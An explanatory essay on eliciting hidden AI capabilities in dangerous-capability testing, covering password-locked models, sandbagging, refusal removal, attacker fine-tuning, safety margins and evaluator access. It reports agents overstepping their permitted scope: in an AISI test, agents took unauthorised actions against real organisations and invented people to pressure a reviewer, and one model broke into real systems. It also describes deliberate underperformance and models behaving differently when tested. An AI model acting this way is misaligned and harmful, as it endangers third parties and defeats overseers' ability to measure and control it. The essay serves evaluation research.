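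Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning usually gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to find solutions already within its reach. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) describes a growing consensus for the second view and presents results against it. But the paper also describes its own gains as bringing out dormant abilities, so its results don't clearly distinguish new abilities from existing ones.

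Knowing the training method also doesn't tell us whether fine-tuning elicited an existing capability or added a new one. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers, which could contain something new because they may come from a stronger model or a long search, though people sometimes assume that this method only elicits. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) found that the gap between models before and after post-training depends on the task. OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 had greatly improved its score in METR's experiment, but we can't tell from the scores how much of the increase was new skill.

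### Locking a skill behind a password

It is much easier to measure what fine-tuning adds when researchers already know what the model can do. Greenblatt and colleagues ensured they knew this by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without it, the models imitated a much weaker model's answers. The researchers could then treat the score with the password as the ceiling and measure how close fine-tuning brought the models to it when the prompt had no password.

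The four hidden skills were realistic: writing code, solving maths problems, explaining a mistake in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from many subjects. The locked models were fairly small, with about 7 billion parameters. On the code-writing task, for example, the locked model imitated a model about a seventh of its size.

On the three tasks that require a written answer, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and increasing the number of demonstrations from four to 512 made little further difference. The multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations. A worked solution contains far more information than the letter of the right option, which carries at most 2 bits and is easy to memorise.

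The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models outperformed it but often stayed well below their ceiling, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Even good demonstrations left a large gap on the code-explanation task, probably because the model couldn't imitate their style well. Demonstrations from the strong model that had supplied the hidden behaviour always brought performance very close to the ceiling, but a tester looking for a real hidden skill won't have such demonstrations.

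### How far does unlocking carry over?

A tester may have good demonstrations for only part of a subject. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained locked models on 512 examples from one area and tested them on others. In maths, training on one topic or difficulty level fully unlocked the others. Unlocking also carried over between maths and coding, and across most multiple-choice subjects, though the results varied by subject.

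The effect carried over between areas even when each had its own password. This is encouraging for safety testing because developers could perhaps use harmless demonstrations to reveal a dangerous skill. But the separate passwords hid the skills less well in the first place, especially where the model had trouble telling the areas apart.

Less encouragingly, training on problems from an area that had never been locked did little to unlock the others. If a model already does its best at school chemistry, training it on more good examples may not unlock a hidden skill in another field. A tester can't know in advance which harmless subjects are locked along with the dangerous one.

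### When there are no good examples

Perhaps nobody can write a good demonstration of the most worrying abilities, but testers can still use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a right answer. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, the locked model tried problems without the password and was rewarded for correct answers.

Two versions of reinforcement learning recovered most of the hidden performance at writing and explaining code in models that had been locked, meaning trained to hide their ability by imitating a weaker model. Maths was harder because the weaker model was so bad at it that the training had few correct answers to reward. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden performance of a model locked to produce random text.

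Reinforcement learning can fail when a model rarely produces correct answers to train on. One method generated 640 answers per round for 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each. If 1% of the answers are right, each round supplies about six correct examples. At one in 100,000, there is a 73% chance that all 32,000 answers would be wrong. Training first on mediocre demonstrations and then rewarding correct answers often worked better than reinforcement learning alone, and took fewer steps.

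### A lock that prompting could not open

Greenblatt and colleagues hadn't tried to make their locks resist clever prompts, so their models were a poor test of prompting. To address this, *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) tested both ordinary password-locked models and models made harder to unlock with circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing when the password is missing.

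One study compared fine-tuning with prompting and with steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the true ability of both kinds of locked model, but steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered what the harder-to-unlock model could do. A team that used only prompts would have underestimated that model's coding ability, and couldn't have detected the error from its own scores.

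*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) tests a new method on both kinds of model. It describes supervised fine-tuning as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one for eliciting sandbagged capability.

### Do real models hide skills this way?

Fine-tuning may recover a password-locked ability more easily than one that is naturally hidden. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their strong models to be good at the task, which made the hidden behaviour unusually easy to elicit. The weak answers were also attempts to imitate strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning a useful starting point. A real model's ability might depend on much more complicated features of its context than the presence of one password.

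They tested part of this worry with tiny models that applied short sequences of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the skill first and were locked afterwards, as in the main experiments, while others were locked from the start of training. The second group needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but did eventually unlock. A tester could easily provide four demonstrations instead of one, but experiments on models this small can't show whether the same ratio holds for a frontier model.

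Real cases are scarce, but Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which is at least a natural example of ability that depends on an irrelevant part of the prompt. The helpful-only version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 still underperformed on a few harmful biology tasks, which suggests that removing refusals doesn't always remove everything that lowers a score. A model might also resist the training itself. The password experiments are therefore good evidence that fine-tuning is a powerful method, but much weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill if it still fails after fine-tuning.

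### Willingness times ability

Refusals are the most common reason a model doesn't show what it can do, and the easiest to study because many models already refuse some requests. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested two families of open-weight models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, before and after removing their safeguards. They scored each model by multiplying its willingness (the share of dangerous requests it complied with) by its ability (its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge).

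To measure knowledge separately from willingness to answer, the researchers checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability, even if it would have refused to give one. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, but it raised willingness from below 5% in most of the original models to as much as 95%. The safeguards had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge.

In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to about 85% in the largest (405 billion). The table shows how this affects the combined score, assuming every model complies with 4% of requests before its safeguards are removed and 95% afterwards.

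| Model size | Accuracy | Score with safeguards | Score without safeguards | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

With safeguards, the two models look almost equally harmless, so testing only the released versions would miss nearly all of the difference between them. The real results followed this pattern in both families, except that one Llama model with 70 billion parameters refused much less than the others from the start. Correcting for guesses makes the effect of size larger. If a model guesses at random when it can't answer a four-option question, a score of 55% means it can answer about 40% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 85% means about 80%.

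Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that multiplying the two averages can give the wrong figure, because it ignores whether the model complies with the requests it can answer. A model that complies with half of dangerous requests and knows half of the answers gets 0.25, but the true figure is zero if it complies only where it knows nothing and 0.5 if it complies exactly where it knows the answer. Knowledge is also measured on harmless questions, and a model may do worse on dangerous ones.

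*FUSE* (2026) made similar measurements on 12 commercial models and also measured how harmful the answers were when a model complied. Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how often they refused, and those that refused more didn't necessarily give less harmful answers when they complied. In some apparent refusals, the service around the model had silently dropped the request, which happened up to 78.6% of the time. Running the weights on one's own computers removes that kind of protection.

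### OpenAI attacks its own model

Before releasing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what the most capable attackers could train it to do. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one as good from scratch.

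Wallace and colleagues first made a helpful-only version of the model, which refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. They then trained one copy for biology, using expert material and a web browser, and another for hacking.

On one biology test's long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After helpful-only training, the model beat the approximate expert score of 20%.

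The other biology results were less dramatic. The fine-tuned model fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had added training data for that task. It scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of practical knowledge and lower on the company's other biology tests. In four outside tests run with SecureBio, it roughly matched o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which a model reaches in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats.

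Most of the biology gain came from ending refusals and from the browser. The hacking version improved so little because neither helped much there. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

The hacking version had trained on 264 capture-the-flag challenges. It did slightly better than the original on professional-level challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures were general, such as managing time badly, mishandling tools and giving up on promising ideas. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively in these areas, and a few hundred more challenges didn't fix the problems.

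The researchers also tried imitation of a stronger model's successful attempts, and had the model choose the best of several possible next steps. Nothing added more than four percentage points. They then estimated how far repetition alone could go, using a version of the formula for repeated attempts that allows for attempts being alike:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

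The attempts are independent if α is 1, but if α is 0.5, a hundred attempts are equivalent to only ten independent ones. The formula, fitted to the model's results, implied that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching a copy of some software could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failed attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

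### How close did OpenAI get to the ceiling?

OpenAI was well placed to do this test because it used the same training methods that had made its reasoning models. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), three outside reviewers of the procedure, METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang, made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as most urgent.

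The model card describes the biology tests as designed to find the model's upper-bound capabilities, but says the hacking scores are probably lower bounds. Both sets of scores seem likely to be lower bounds, because Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and fairly small training sets, which included no real undiscovered software flaws. They also say that much harmful ability depends on knowledge rather than reasoning, so further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out might add more of this ability.

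OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half for gpt-oss, but some evidence suggests that this filtering made little difference. Its o4-mini model, which had no such cut, did about equally well on biology after the same training to stop it refusing requests. The comparison involves only two models, which may differ in other ways, and gpt-oss was still trained on about half of the data in those datasets.

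The conclusion that the release added little danger is better supported than the scores. Existing open-weight models came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss on most biology tests, even though OpenAI hadn't fine-tuned them or given them the same tools. The same effort would presumably have improved them too, making gpt-oss look less exceptional.

### What can an attacker do for $36?

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, asked how much an attacker could gain with very little money and no outside help. They ran the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on the InterCode-CTF challenges that Palisade had also used. With eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, they improved its performance by more than 40% over a baseline of 58% in a single attempt, so the best result was above 81%.

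Most of that gain didn't come from fine-tuning. The most effective method didn't change the weights, but had the model rewrite its own prompt after each failure and try again. Part of the gain also comes from comparing one attempt with several, which is fair only when the attacker can retry without consequences.

Wei and colleagues let the model try 54 practice challenges, then fine-tuned it to imitate its 33 successful runs. It then did better on the 36 test challenges, however many attempts it was allowed. Because no stronger model or human expert supplied new knowledge, this is about as close to pure elicitation as training gets.

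Training for longer made the model's answers less varied. After ten passes instead of five through the 33 runs, it was more likely to solve a practice challenge on the first try, but less likely to solve it when given many tries. A tester who wants the best of ten attempts should therefore stop training earlier than one who cares about a single attempt.

Self-training also costs more at the start, because the attacker has to build and run practice tasks before seeing any benefit. On a budget of $36, rewriting prompts is the better choice. The comparison changes if the target allows only one attempt, because an agent locked out after its first mistake can't learn from it and has to prepare beforehand.

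### Fine-tuning can make a model look weaker

Careless training can damage a model, and a tester who doesn't notice may report a lower score than a good prompt would have produced. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models to remove their safeguards, and a judge rated the models' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than before. The loss was smaller in larger models. Multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, so a team that checked only that would have missed the damage. Another method of removing the safeguards caused almost no loss of quality.

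The source of the training examples seems to matter. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) found that training a model on another model's reasoning can make it less capable. That fits OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss didn't improve when trained on a stronger model's successful hacking runs, although having gpt-oss reword those runs first didn't help either. Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by training the model on its own outputs.

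A sensible tester would measure general ability before and after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did, and report the higher of the two dangerous-capability scores. If the fine-tuned model does worse than the original, the training has failed, and its low score is not evidence of the limit of the model's capabilities.

### Open-weight models in 2026

Including fine-tuning in a test is most justified when anyone can download the model's weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls capability tests under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before release. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that attackers could take models trained on biological data and fine-tune them on public datasets.

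Some recent open-weight models can be tested without first removing refusals. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark. GLM-5.2's scores are therefore close to what a helpful-only version would get, but the Claude results show very little about what Claude can do. NIST dealt with this problem in its tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, by comparing it with American closed models whose system-level safeguards were off. Neither comparison measures how much more capable a determined attacker could make GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 with further training.

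Moonshot, Kimi's developer, tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). If the released model scores low on hacking, the removal may have worked, but it is also possible that a handful of demonstrations could restore the skill.

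Fine-tuning could help show whether Moonshot's model lacks the ability to hack or has an ability that prompting doesn't reveal. If four examples of successful hacking bring its score up to that of similar models, the ability was already there. If it takes thousands, Moonshot has removed something, and the number roughly indicates how much fine-tuning an attacker would need to restore it. OpenAI's experience with biology data is a reason to run this test before trusting the filter. Hacking may be even harder to filter out, because a model that can find and fix bugs in ordinary software already has much of what it needs to exploit them.

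## How do developers and regulators allow for abilities their tests missed?

Developers can allow for abilities their tests missed by leaving a safety margin, which means strengthening safeguards while a model's score is still below the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic once set itself a numerical margin but found that it couldn't predict one with confidence, and the main sections of its current policy don't include one. The EU's code of practice requires a margin but lets companies choose its size.

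### How the size of the margin changes the decision

METR's example protocol recommends a margin because people may get more out of a model after the test than the evaluators did. The developer may improve the model before the next round of tests. Outsiders may also find better techniques, especially if somebody steals the weights.

A company might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if an attacker could use it to complete half of a set of dangerous hacking tasks. If its testers get the model to complete 40%, the company has to guess how much a better effort would raise that score. It could base its guess on several of the gaps researchers have measured.

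| Assumed gap | Basis | Estimated score | Over the 50% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 points | METR's extra work on GPT-4, from 30% to 38% | 48% | No |
| A factor of 1.27 | The same result, expressed as a ratio | 51% | Yes |
| 16 points | The top of the uncertainty around METR's result | 56% | Yes |
| 62 points | Palisade's work on GPT-4o, from 31% to 93% | Over 100% | Yes |

The first two rows use the same experiment but lead to opposite decisions. With the margin in the last row, even a model that solved nothing would count as dangerous, so no model could pass.

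The right margin depends on how good the test was. METR started with a competent set-up, while Palisade started with an old scaffold and a single attempt. A company whose test resembles Palisade's starting point would do better to fix the test than to add 62 points to the result.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Under Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, tests were meant to give a warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous ability. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one field to establish this buffer. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques couldn't predict a buffer with confidence.

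Some of the tests also left out basic elicitation, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic thought the risk of having substantially underestimated its models was low. But by Davidson and colleagues' estimates, leaving out step-by-step prompting alone could use up between a small part and all of a sixfold buffer.

Anthropic had also finished one round of tests three days late because its staff were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that testers wouldn't have to rush. This seems sensible, but a longer interval needs a larger margin. If hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI once estimated, they grow about 1.6-fold in three months and 2.4-fold in six.

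Such a buffer also depends on the warning signs appearing first. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. The dangerous ability may follow the warning sign so closely that it arrives before the next test, or the two may appear together because they have the same cause. For example, a better elicitation method, such as a scaffold that lets a model run and debug programs, might raise its scores on easy and hard hacking tasks at the same time.

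### What the current texts require

The EU's code has the most detailed requirements on elicitation effort. Companies that sign it must match the skill of likely misusers and leave a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation. The margin has to be appropriate to the risk, but the code gives no number. The code also calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without specifying what this means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

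Anthropic's commitments on elicitation have become less specific. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to test models without the safety training that could hide their abilities, and to do at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and reducing refusals. In the main sections of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company promises only to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations. Those sections contain no rule about fine-tuning or about testing models without that safety training.

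Anthropic says AI is changing too fast for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, so the company now aims to make a strong overall argument about risk instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic also judges its own arguments: "They decide what is a good argument." According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next capability level.

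The flexible approach lets Anthropic discuss doubts that a numerical margin would hide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognise tests more often, than the company believes. But a reader can't tell how much stronger those capabilities would have to be to change Anthropic's decision.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework is more explicit about elicitation. Under it, testers should use the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses, and should treat the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities. The framework also calls for fine-tuning when attackers could do it too, such as when OpenAI releases the weights. It doesn't quantify the remaining uncertainty. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules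 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, explicitly included a safety buffer, as Barnett and Thiergart note. The company has also set alert thresholds below the level it considers critical. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.

### Acting on preliminary evidence

A developer can respond before its tests are conclusive, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, announced stronger monitoring and security on preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did reach it. The threshold describes what a model can do "with the right tools and access", so a low score in a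 bare chat window wouldn't have shown that Astra fell below it.

Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring in the early response at about 20%. If the later tests had cleared Astra, OpenAI would have taken on that overhead for a model that didn't need it. A company under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to prefer a small margin, and a vague rule makes it easier to choose one.

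OpenAI has since proposed acting earlier still. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A test just before release comes too late if a model can do damage during training. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, accordingly describes separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

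Anthropic has tried to measure whether its red team keeps up with outsiders. It aimed to build an internal method that could find ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays people to report weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with the bounties it had run since April. Such a comparison could justify a smaller margin, but only for attempts to bypass those filters, because it doesn't measure how much help the model could give someone who got past them.

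### Does anyone test the most capable version?

In the 2025 post *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler criticised companies for not testing versions trained to be as good as possible at one dangerous task. He credited OpenAI as the only company that had committed to testing such versions, but found little public evidence that it was doing so. A few months later, OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss for biology and hacking and tested them.

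A developer that relies on a model lacking some ability has much weaker evidence for that if it never tried fine-tuning the model. A commenter who had worked on early dangerous-capability tests recalled saying in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. That seems too strong, because prompts and tools alone improved GPT-4 Turbo's results on CyberSecEval 2 enough to change the conclusion about what the model could do.

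Another commenter objected that nobody can test the most capable version at release, because people keep building better scaffolds and specialised versions for as long as they use the model. Adler agreed, but replied that companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. This omission is harder to excuse, since the company has already paid for the training.

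There are reasonable arguments against fine-tuning every model for every danger. It takes specialist data and staff time, and if it succeeds, the company has created a dangerous copy that someone might steal. The test may also be unrealistic, because if the weights stay on the company's servers and customers can't fine-tune them, an ordinary criminal will never have a version trained for hacking.

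The last argument depends on the company's security. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could already steal frontier weights, and a state could also afford the fine-tuning. A developer that skips fine-tuning because its weights are secure should therefore say which attackers it expects to keep out, and leave a larger safety margin for the others. Training on harmless examples would be a cheaper and safer compromise. In the password experiments, it unlocked hidden skills in related subjects, though not reliably.

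Recent system cards show that developers' practice is uneven. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview's biological abilities using a helpful-only version of the model and research tools, which went further than its current policy explicitly requires. OpenAI's fullest published account of fine-tuning for dangerous tasks is still the one for gpt-oss. Many published results omit the token budget.

### What can outside evaluators see?

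Outside evaluators can check whether a developer tried hard enough to find a model's abilities, but until recently they had little access to unreleased models. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, reported that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in early 2023 and seemed to have had no special access since.

Outside evaluators had much better access by late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information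 and ask for delays.

Both companies still chose their outside evaluators. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight, and Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the evaluators' independence and the science behind their tests. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they select. It proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

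Governments also test models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House finalised a framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, but companies can decline to take part.

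Even a well-established government tester can lose access to new models. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share models with AISI before release. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph story covered in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by December AISI had results for two of OpenAI's Astra models, which beat its hardest hacking test.

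Some limits on access protect legitimate secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) notes that evaluators have secrets too. If an evaluator sends its private test questions to a company's servers, the company could see them, and they might end up in the next model's training data.

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators now need white-box access, which lets them examine a model's internal workings as well as its replies, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Apollo is an evaluator and would benefit from such access, but the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, supports its argument.

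The main objection in Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is that access to a model does not show what it can do. An assessor working inside the company can still miss most of a model's abilities by testing it with a plain prompt and a small budget. A clean result justifies a small margin for missed abilities only if the assessor reports how hard they tried, whether they could fine-tune the model, and how often the same test finds an ability that researchers have planted. An embedded assessor is at least well placed to ask for these things.

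### When a strong test causes harm

The conditions that bring out a model's full ability can also let it do real damage. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It gave the models internet access, which a human attacker would have, and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' maximum ability. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs.

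In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of discovering the activity and found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, spread over 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

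Mistakes in the test also contributed. Some prompts wrongly led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its permitted scope. But agents also overstepped in some runs with correct instructions, so better prompts alone wouldn't have prevented the problem.

Irregular had the same problem as AISI when somebody connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. OpenAI reported in August that one of its models had exploited a real website, apparently treating it as part of the simulation. Irregular paused those evaluations. OpenAI's models had already broken into Hugging Face during an internal test.

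AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the July incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) announced that most testing could resume. By then AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them.

These precautions could also make a model look weaker than it is. An agent in a sealed network has only the tools the evaluator provided, while a real attacker's agent can download any tool it needs. If the missing tools lower the model's score, the safety margin should grow to compensate. Evaluators can reduce this effect by copying useful software and websites into the test network, though they will struggle to predict everything a capable agent might look for.
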